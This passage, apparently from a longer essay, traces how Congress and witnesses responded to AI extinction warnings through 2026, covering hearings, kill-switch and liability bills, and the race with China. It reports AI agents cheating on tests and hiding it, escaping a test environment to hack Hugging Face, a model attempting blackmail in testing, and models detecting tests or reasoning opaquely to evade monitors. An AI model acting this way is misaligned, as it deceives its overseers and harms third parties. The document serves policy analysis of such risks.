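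Blumenthal also told the Altman story again that day, this time saying that Altman had "shared his worst fear that AI could cause significant harm to the world". This version was accurate and no longer mentioned unemployment, but it also left out the sentence about the continued existence of humanity that Blumenthal had read aloud in May 2023.

### What became law, and why misunderstanding does not explain it

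None of these proposals became law. The framework never became a bill in that Congress, and AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted. Romney's bill expired when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Blumenthal and Hawley had also introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote in December 2023, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected, and it went no further. The closest thing to an enacted response was a passage from the armed services committees in the annual defence act of December 2024. The passage declared it American policy that AI should not compromise the need for human action in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

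The executive branch did more than Congress. In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute, which had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic by the time of the insiders' hearing. But Congress had not written the order or the institute into law, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

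The July hearing largely refutes the explanation that the senators did not understand what they had heard, though the exchange of 16 May supports it. By July the chairman could describe an AI that resists shutdown, accepted that experts feared extinction, and was asking about agencies and countermeasures. He also had a co-sponsor from the other party. Yet no law followed, the same result as if he had gone on thinking about unemployment. He was only one senator in a hundred, and his understanding might have produced a law if forty others had shared it. But in that case the problem was that too few senators were paying attention, and a better answer from Altman in May would not have fixed that.

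Turning warnings of extinction into questions about elections or children's safety gave senators subjects they knew, but it did not produce a statute either. By September 2024, two of Klobuchar's election bills had cleared the Rules Committee, but Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had objections, and she told the insiders' hearing that she feared they would not reach the floor in time. The Senate had passed Blumenthal and Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to three, but it did not become law in that Congress.

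## Congress in 2025 and early 2026: competition with China and economic growth

Sam Altman next testified before Congress on 8 May 2025, two years after his exchange with Blumenthal, at a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans had since won the presidency and the Senate, and the committee's chairman was Ted Cruz, who had blocked Blumenthal and Hawley's liability bill in December 2023. In the 2023 hearings, members had mostly brought up China when someone suggested a pause. Cruz made China the subject of this hearing, which he called "Winning the AI Race".

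### Altman returns to the Senate

In the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz opened by saying that "America has to beat China in the AI race". He offered a choice between the light regulation that Congress adopted for the internet in the 1990s and "the command and control policies of Europe". He complained that President Biden's executive order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, disagreed with him about standards, but she too said "I am all for winning".

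All four witnesses ran companies that sell AI or the computing power it runs on: Altman, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data-centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. In his written statement, Altman predicted artificial general intelligence "during President Trump's time in office" and conceded that it would bring "new risk areas", which he did not name. When he spoke, he left his script to describe learning to program late at night as a boy in a St Louis attic.

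Most of the questions were about supply. Tim Sheehy of Montana joked that he was "worried about Terminator and Skynet" but slept better knowing these witnesses were in charge. He then asked each of them to say in five words or fewer what they needed from government, and Smith said "More electricians". Other senators asked about power plants, wetlands permits, foreign engineers, and what Utah could do to attract a data centre. Bernie Moreno asked about protecting children from chatbots, and Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and newspapers. Klobuchar also quoted a columnist who thought no one could know whether AI was leading to "heaven or hell", but the only dangers she named were scams and people who want to do harm. Cruz replied with a law professor's joke about hell and asked the witnesses whether America or China was winning.

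In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted "zero" mentions of existential risk. His count matches the official record for the first ten senators who asked questions. For the rest, it rests on his own abridged and rather mocking paraphrase. In that version, John Fetterman asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI progress could outrun human understanding, and Altman answered that systems would improve themselves, which was exciting and called for some caution. Smith mentioned chemical, biological and nuclear misuse while discussing chip exports. Mowshowitz made his count within days of the hearing, so it could not include the witnesses' answers to senators' written questions, which fill more than thirty printed pages. Probably nobody spoke of extinction in the room, though Fetterman came close.

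Altman had also changed his position. In 2023 he had asked for an agency to license the most capable systems. Cruz now cited SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor had vetoed, and asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be. Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous". When Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. The senators did not press him on the change. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, described them as largely friendly and deferential.

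### The race argument

The argument behind the hearing is stronger than anyone there made it sound. If the United States slows down to make advanced AI safe and China does not, Chinese developers will build the most powerful systems first, and Americans will have no say in how carefully they do it. A system that escapes its operators in Hangzhou endangers Ohio as much as one that escapes in California, so the United States would give up its lead and gain no safety. A lead also has some safety value, because a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still finish first, while one that is level with its rival will be tempted to skip the tests.

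The argument assumes that China will keep developing AI whatever America does, that its developers would be less careful, and that the winner will stay in control of what it has built. An extinction-level warning contradicts the last assumption. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hurried American project had a 20 per cent chance of losing control and a hurried Chinese one 25 per cent. An American victory would then reduce the risk by five percentage points, while an agreement under which both sides stopped would remove most of it. If America stopped alone, the 25 per cent risk would remain. Someone who fully accepts the warning can therefore still refuse to stop alone, and the dispute is then about whether Beijing would agree to limits and whether anyone could verify its compliance.

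Little of this applied to the race that the witnesses described in May. Smith said the outcome would depend mainly on whose technology the rest of the world adopts, since 78 per cent of people live outside the United States and China. His example was Huawei, the Chinese company that had beaten Western firms in selling telephone networks to developing countries. A country that falls behind in that kind of race loses customers, but nobody dies as a result. The senators moved between the two kinds of race without distinguishing them, so the urgency of the race to superhuman AI became an argument for faster permits and more chip exports.

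### Loss of control at the China committee

In June 2025 the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, set up to examine competition with China, held a hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Despite the title, its members discussed losing control of AI more seriously than the Commerce Committee had. The following account comes from *Congress Asks Better Questions*, which thezvi wrote from the video.

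Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army". He said that AGI, American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe", and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The act would require such systems to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. thezvi pointed out that nobody knows how to make a system meet either requirement.

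Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that there were two races. One was the ordinary contest with China for economic and military advantage. He described the other as humanity against time, in which any nation that developed superintelligence could lose control of it. Beall still wanted America to compete by protecting its technology and selling it abroad, but also to talk to China about a narrow set of dangers and how to verify limits. Jack Clark of Anthropic said winning was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" because "We have to get safety right". He thought systems resembling a country of geniuses in a data centre could be possible by late 2026 or early 2027.

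Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked Clark about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark said that safety testing might reduce such behaviour. Dunn said, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." He then asked the third witness, the defence strategist Thomas Mahnken, what strategic mistakes Congress might make in a world with AGI. Mahnken named weak export controls and overregulation, and did not mention losing control of AI.

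Representative Johnson asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark compared AI to cars, saying that airbags and seat belts help cars sell. The comparison is reasonable for today's products, since businesses prefer reliable software, but it would not apply if safety required not building a system. Mahnken answered that too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, and that nobody in China was having a similar conversation.

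Seth Moulton came closest to arguing that losing control of AI would harm both sides. He wanted an international agreement, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit what adversaries might do with AI "at the extremes", and asked Beall what it should cover. Beall began with missile systems and autonomous weapons, and time ran out just as he reached superintelligence. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii also raised superintelligence, but only after two other questions, and left no time for an answer.

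Rivalry with China gave the committee a reason to discuss loss of control, much as King's account of jurisdiction would predict, since a runaway AI system might be Chinese. But it also made concern about safety look suspect. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given its staff's links to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. Clark answered that the company had "a simple goal", to win the race and make reliable technology. The aim of beating China also led to opposite positions on chip exports. Clark wanted tighter controls, while Cruz and his witnesses had welcomed the end of Biden's limits on chip sales.

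### The ban on state AI laws

Congress came closest to turning the race argument into law when it tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a clause in its budget proposal barring states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The ban exempted laws that help companies build and use AI. The committee proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones, so the country would have had almost no AI-specific law.

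Cruz had already asked witnesses at his own hearing whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" without state laws, and all four broadly favoured a single federal approach, according to thezvi's paraphrase of the closing minutes. Intrator had testified earlier that a "patchwork" of rules would disadvantage American companies in the global race. At the China committee in June, Darin LaHood also warned of a patchwork of states. Clark agreed that a federal framework would be better, but said that powerful AI was coming soon and that a ban on state laws without a framework would leave a vacuum.

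The House passed the ban as part of the budget bill. Cruz then rewrote it for the Senate as a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Marsha Blackburn, who had focused on privacy and country singers in the 2023 hearings, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz but abandoned it and moved to strike the ban with Cantwell. She objected that the ban would let technology companies keep exploiting children and creative artists.

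Two hearings had focused on competition with China, and that concern persuaded the House to support a ban on state AI laws. The Senate overwhelmingly rejected the ban because of worries about children, musicians and states' rights. Senators did not need to believe that AI could cause extinction to vote against it, but their vote left states free to pass laws on catastrophic AI risks, as California did that autumn. Presenting AI as a source of familiar harms had produced no statute in 2023 and 2024, but it kept the ban from passing in 2025.

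President Trump pursued the same aim without Congress through an executive order in December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the White House to draft a federal framework that would override them, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). The following month, Cantwell told the Commerce Committee, "We cannot tell states to stand down from protecting their kids."

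### Spring 2026: three meetings

On 3 March 2026 a Senate Commerce subcommittee under Ted Budd of North Carolina held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here meant catching misdiagnoses and reducing accidents. Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, a company that makes software for radiologists, said that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable an estimated 800,000 Americans a year. A Siemens manager said industrial AI had halved the time that machines stood idle. Budd warned that China was "in a prime position to diffuse AI quickly and broadly", and a robotics founder warned that Chinese humanoid robots send data to remote servers. The only witness from outside industry, Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, complained that the federal government had missed its own 2019 target for AI research funding. The hearing also promoted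 a bill by Budd and Fetterman to create a network of automated laboratories, which had cleared committee in February and was on its way to the Senate floor.

Six weeks later, on 16 April, members of a House Oversight subcommittee met executives and academics for a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". They raised federal workers' use of chatbots, pornographic deepfakes, the war with Iran and energy use, according to an Associated Press story that Rep. Dave Min's office republished as *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in this race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said "I don't think it's going to kill us", but wanted serious government funding for safety research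 because people need to know more about how the models work. Beall, who had described the second race ten months earlier, warned that Congress risked losing America's competitive edge if it ignored national security concerns, according to the story.

Crane's question was one of the most direct any member had asked, and Crane asked it within the framing of AI as a race. But the roundtable was an informal discussion with no bill before it, and the story mentions no resulting legislation or demand for documents. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to put guardrails in place.

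The clearest challenge to the race argument came on 29 April, when Senator Bernie Sanders questioned four scientists at the Capitol, two of whom joined by video from Beijing. Sanders convened the livestreamed panel himself, and it lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). A machine-written summary wrongly labelled it a hearing of the Senate health, education and labour committee.

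Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark of MIT said that Hinton was "sugarcoating it", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Tegmark put the risk of ending civilisation "a lot higher than 20%" if companies went ahead with no regulation. He cited a paper by his own group, then asked the audience which species is in the cages at the Washington zoo. The comparison explains why a smarter species might take control, but it doesn't show whether the risk is 5 per cent or 50. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that Hinton's personal estimate was nearer 50 per cent and that Hinton lowered it out of respect for other experts.

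Sanders said there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate. His statement leaves out the July 2023 hearing, though only four senators spoke at it.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs a Chinese government committee of experts on AI, said it was inaccurate to describe China and America as being in a race, since companies from elsewhere could overtake both. He proposed that the two countries work together on safety standards because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". Beall had run out of time to develop this reply to the race argument. It mattered that the reply came from Beijing, because Mahnken had told the House that nobody there was discussing safety. It is weaker evidence that China would accept limits, since Xue described Chinese policy as a balance between innovation and safety and offered cooperation on standards and protocols,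 not a halt.

Before the panel met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent countered its framing by writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. He kept the word "safety" but changed the danger it referred to. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders told reporters that if Trump could sit down with President Xi, scientists could sit down with each other. The *Washington Post* called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House and Beijing were themselves considering AI as a topic for the two presidents' coming summit.

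Sanders's panel could not subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor. He next planned a private, hour-long bipartisan briefing for senators on 16 September 2026 with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Hawley held a public hearing on AI the same month.

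## Congress in autumn 2026: extinction warnings become hacking and liability

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic after four months there, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had given up his equity to say so. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). These warnings were more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction, which gave neither a date nor a probability.

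### The first week

By the end of that week, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to "wake up". President Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction.

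When questioned on a daytime television show, Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". This was a change of vocabulary for Cruz, who sixteen months earlier had complained that Biden's order made AI look dangerous. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), his Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks on a bill, with OpenAI as the most supportive company, but members still agreed on very little.

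The most concrete response, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced before the warning. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human telling them to. Ted Lieu, who had signed the 2023 statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or slow a dangerous model, with penalties of up to $20 million per violation. In quotations that Lieu's office published, the sponsors spoke of preventing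 "catastrophic harm", and Moran added that AI should keep advancing.

So when Coxon's post created a demand for bills, Lieu had one ready, much as Kingdon would expect. Lieu's bill fits the warning better than most bills do. A kill switch addresses the point in the loss-of-control argument where people notice that a system is doing the wrong thing and try to turn it off. It works if they notice in time and the system doesn't stop them, so it is better suited to the agents of 2026 than to the superhuman systems that frighten Coxon.

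Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, came closest to what Coxon wanted when they promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. In August, Casar and eighteen other House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call the heads of the AI companies to testify under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues 2026). They began their letter with the hacking incidents and the danger to hospitals and banks, warned that a much larger catastrophe might follow, and then turned to unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression.

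Sanders also used Coxon's post to invite senators to his private briefing on 16 September. His letter said that "Congress needs SERIOUS discussions about this issue" (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). One of the speakers, Ajeya Cotra, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Sanders proposed to discuss that incident together with the dangers AI poses to humanity as a whole.

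The House leadership did not join in, and Johnson used the four working days left before a six-week election recess for a bill on data centres. Many Democrats were already talking about taking up AI in 2027, if they won. Not all of them believed the warning. A senior Democrat on one committee, whom Solender did not name, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility for it. This fits the reading in which a member understands the claim and discounts it, a view legislators rarely state so plainly on a public record.

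### How the warning reached a disaster subcommittee

The first hearing after the warning took place on 30 September, before the Senate Homeland Security Committee's Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census. It was held in this unlikely venue because Josh Hawley chaired the subcommittee.

Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI from that chair in the week of Coxon's post. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes his letter to Sam Altman, which demanded internal communications about the break-in by 1 October. Hawley wrote that he would also look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and referred to the warnings from Anthropic's staff. He then asked what would happen if AI agents hacked infrastructure, banks or utilities. His final question was "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The letter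 had moved from extinction to hacking to liability three weeks before any witness spoke.

King's account of committee turf explains the middle step, since a homeland security subcommittee can claim AI as a source of attacks. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's hearing page, *Rogue AI* (2026), gives the full title as "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The word "rogue" comes from people who fear losing control of AI, but the rest of the title would suit a hearing on foreign hackers. Disaster management might have suited the subject because it includes preparing for disasters, but the field is built around relief and rebuilding, which assume that some people survive.

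Altman declined Hawley's invitation, and OpenAI pointed out that it had come only on the Friday before, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The day before the hearing, Trump and Johnson had met privately with AI executives at the White House, where the executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

### Five witnesses and what senators made of them

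Three of the five witnesses study the behaviour of AI systems. Kokotajlo, who published his opening statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Painter spoke for METR, which tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Hobbhahn appeared for Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and wrote about it in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026). The other two were Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers.

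| Witness | What he warned of | How senators took it up |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Companies will hand AI research over to AIs and may not notice when those go wrong | Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing down would help China |
| Painter | OpenAI's agents cheated on their tests and hid it, and the break-in was a by-product | Hawley asked who should pay; Andy Kim worried about incidents nobody reports |
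| Hobbhahn | Models deceive people on purpose and are becoming harder to monitor | Ruben Gallego asked how soon people would be unable to follow a model's reasoning |
| Ohm | Hacking laws depend on proving human intent | Hawley promoted a liability bill |
| Gaudette | Attackers use AI to go after utilities faster and with less skill | Members asked how to protect government computers |

Kokotajlo gave the fullest account of how people might lose control of AI. He told the subcommittee that AIs already write almost all the code at the leading companies, and he guessed there was about a 50 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. People would then resemble the board of a company staffed entirely by AIs, dependent on the AIs' own explanations of what was happening. He thought misbehaviour would also become harder to spot because models increasingly know when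 someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting very good at hacking and could hide what they had done. He said "we may not notice until it is too late" if something like the July incident happened in a year or two with far more capable systems.

He wanted Congress to bring about much more openness and to limit the race itself. METR had been allowed to examine a single incident and had six days on OpenAI's premises, which he compared to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. To limit the race, he cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to something like 10 per cent.

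Kokotajlo's statement does not contain the word "extinction". He said "too late" and "a recipe for disaster". Altman had softened his own fear in the same way in 2023, perhaps because he had a product to sell, but that would not explain Kokotajlo's wording, since he had no product. A witness with five minutes and a sceptical panel may calculate that senators will listen longer to an account of how things go wrong than to a description of the final outcome. Painter was more cautious still and told the senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what researchers had observed.

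Hobbhahn testified that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack, but that it was an offshoot of something more ambitious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had worked out how to cheat on OpenAI's tests and had then spent days trying to hide it. He told the senators that these incidents were "our warning shots" and that people might be less lucky next time. According to his written account, Anthropic's Claude could make the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026, but methods for keeping such systems honest had not improved nearly as fast.

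Gaudette described a different danger, people misusing AI. His example was an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The remedies he proposed, such as better information sharing and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack, would have made sense at any cybersecurity hearing in the past fifteen years.

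### Hacking, products and China

Hawley understood the extinction warning but openly shifted the focus to hacking. He said he was unsure that AI would go as far as extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Blumenthal was less forthcoming about his own shift in focus in May 2023.

The hacking category also fits better than usual, because hacking laws apply to intruders and in July 2026 the AI was the intruder. But it leaves out the part of Painter's evidence that came before the break-in. If the agents had cheated on their tests and hidden it without touching anyone else's computers, there would have been no victim, no offence and probably no hearing. Yet their deception of the people testing them matters more for loss of control than the damage to Hugging Face does.

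Hawley moved from hacking to product liability by calling AI agents "a product". If a reckless company's product crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, the people who made it should be responsible. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had announced a bill called the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would confirm that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Hawley also firmly opposed concessions to the companies, above all the antitrust exemption that some of them wanted so that they could coordinate on safety.

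Other Republicans mostly talked about China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wants to destroy the American way of life. Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Peters, a Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Kokotajlo's statement had prompted these remarks, but the senators were responding to a somewhat different proposal from his. He had asked for less computing power to go into automating research, not for a halt. He also argued that slower American progress would slow China's, presumably because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models.

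Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged this assumption. China has severely restricted the internet and social media, he said, so why would it let rogue agents "go crazy" in an economy and society it controls so tightly? It is a good question, but a government can censor its citizens strictly and still let a few laboratories take large risks. Gallego then asked Hobbhahn how far away AI systems were from communicating in a form people cannot follow. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and nobody has a reliable way to monitor that. Of the exchanges reporters recorded, this one was closest to the witnesses' warning.

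Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, raised fraud and harm to children, but she also asked about incident reporting, which is a practical question about loss of control whether or not she thought of it that way. Blumenthal promoted Hawley's bill, which Blumenthal co-sponsors, to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for "adverse AI incidents". Those include loss of control, but also foreign adversaries turning a system into a weapon and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Loss of control was not among the headings of the two senators' 2023 framework, so its inclusion in the bill is some progress, even alongside such different harms.

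### What liability can and cannot do

Ohm's advice went further than Hawley's bill. He told the senators that existing law already allows some claims, such as negligence suits and federal action against unfair business practices, but that criminal statutes generally require proof of intent and that Congress wrote them with human beings in mind. He suggested letting people sue AI developers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and urged strict liability where AI agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. He also recommended a general privacy law, a very common recommendation at these hearings.

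In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Hawley's standard, recklessness, is harder to prove because the plaintiff must show that the company disregarded a serious risk. Under strict liability, the plaintiff only has to show that the company's activity caused the harm, however careful the company was. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives. LawAI, a think tank on AI law, notes that Congress created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment, and it argues for the same rule when AI contributes to attacks that target infrastructure or use weapons of mass destruction.

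Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that its agents will cause $200 million of damage to hospitals. If it must pay for the damage in every case, it faces an expected bill of $10 million a year, and any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth buying. The developer, which knows the system best, works out which precautions those are, so legislators don't have to. This appeals strongly to members, including Hawley, who doubt that an agency could keep up with the technology.

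Liability becomes a weaker deterrent as the harm grows beyond what a company can pay. Take a company worth $1 trillion and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion. With extinction the expected bill is zero, because no plaintiff, court or company would remain. The law can also add little to executives' incentive to avoid extinction, because they would die too. If they go ahead anyway, it is because they think the risk is small or expect a rival to take it, and the prospect of damages changes neither belief.

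Defenders of liability have a good reply. The failures that could end in catastrophe should first show up as smaller ones with victims who can sue, so liability can change how companies behave before a catastrophe happens. A company that has to pay for every incident like the one at Hugging Face will spend more on containing and monitoring its agents, its insurers will demand inspections, and opposing lawyers will get to read its internal documents. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed going further, with punitive damages after a near miss that reflect how much worse the accident could have been.

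How much liability helps depends on whether small failures continue to precede large ones. Hobbhahn feared that models would become "competent schemers" that hide their aims to avoid being caught or shut down. Such a model would cause few small accidents, so the company would have little to pay for until the large one. A company that pays for visible misbehaviour may also train its models until the misbehaviour is no longer visible. Kokotajlo called this kind of repair duct tape and noted that the agents in the July incident had apparently scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

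Liability may also work too slowly. Gary Marcus warned Hawley in 2023 that a lawsuit can take a decade, while Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be automated within about two years. An injunction could be quicker. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the July break-in. Instead of damages, it asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Even an injunction requires an earlier incident and someone to sue over it.

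Strict liability would be a useful law for the years before any catastrophe, and probably a better one than the recklessness standard in Hawley's own bill, but it can't replace rules that apply before a system is built. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also found limits in each approach it examined to liability for autonomous AI, and called for more work on combining them. The day before the hearing, Toh's *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (2026) urged Congress to look for systemic failures with a view to regulation, which is a broader inquiry than Hawley's question about who pays.

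### A committee for AI

Gallego also proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu privately suggested one to the House Democratic leadership, but Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, was undecided in September. Solender's sources mostly thought the idea was popular and had a decent chance. Some members privately bristled because a new panel might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction.

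The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported the idea of a select committee, saying it "would be a waste" for the member's own staff to learn a great deal about AI when the committee could do the work for them. Saving staff time is a less flattering reason than urgency, but it fits King's account. Committees defend subjects they already control and are glad to give up those that use staff time and bring in nothing. AI may be both kinds of subject, since the Commerce and Judiciary committees already control parts of it that they value.

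The effect of a select committee on AI would depend largely on its powers, which nobody had yet settled. Congress usually creates select committees to study a subject, and most cannot send bills to the floor, unlike the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which after 1946 controlled nearly everything in its field. A House select committee also lapses with each Congress unless the new House renews it. An AI committee set up on those terms could become the place where members send extinction warnings so that committees with more power need not deal with them. A better outcome seems possible, since in 2025 members of the House's China committee took loss of control of AI more seriously than the Senate Commerce Committee did, perhaps because they had fewer other subjects to protect.

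### Three bills and an election

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in the other powers they would grant, which suggests that their sponsors had different dangers in mind.

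| Proposal | Danger it seems built for | Distinctive power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | A model that the regulator finds dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | An advanced model that reaches the public unchecked | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A model that acts against others in ways nobody intended, or AI that improves too fast | Government evaluators inside companies, developer liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

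Altman asked for approval before release in 2023 and called it disastrous in 2025. It would be a strong check on misuse, because criminals can mostly use only what companies release. It would be a weaker check on loss of control, which can happen before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the automated researchers Kokotajlo describes would do most of their work inside the companies, before the public saw anything.

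The SAFE AI Act would come closer to what the witnesses described. Its liability clause covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, which fits the July incident almost exactly. It would also put evaluators inside the companies, which is close to what Hobbhahn recommended. Of these measures, only the power to limit how fast capabilities grow could slow the race Kokotajlo described. But most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, three months before Kokotajlo's even-odds date.

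The sponsors also disagree with other members about which department should be in charge. Lieu and Moran would give the off switch to Homeland Security, Hawley and Blumenthal would give the testing to Energy, and the three newer proposals would all put Commerce in charge. Each department answers to different committees, so choosing a department also determines which members of Congress will oversee AI.

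In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they will take control in January 2027. Every bill still pending on 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hawley will lose his chairmanship and control of his investigation of OpenAI, which his Democratic successor may continue or drop.

Voters gave the new majority little mandate to act on extinction. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blame on data centres. Any bill the new Congress passed would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. In early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

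## The British Parliament, 2023 to 2026: from twelve challenges to "guardrails for growth"

British select committees have to publish their conclusions, so it is easier to see what legislators made of the extinction warning in Westminster than in Washington. Between August 2023 and November 2026, the science and business committees of the Commons and the communications committee of the Lords each mentioned the danger in some form in a long report on AI. They disagreed about how likely it was and what kind of problem it posed.

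### Number twelve

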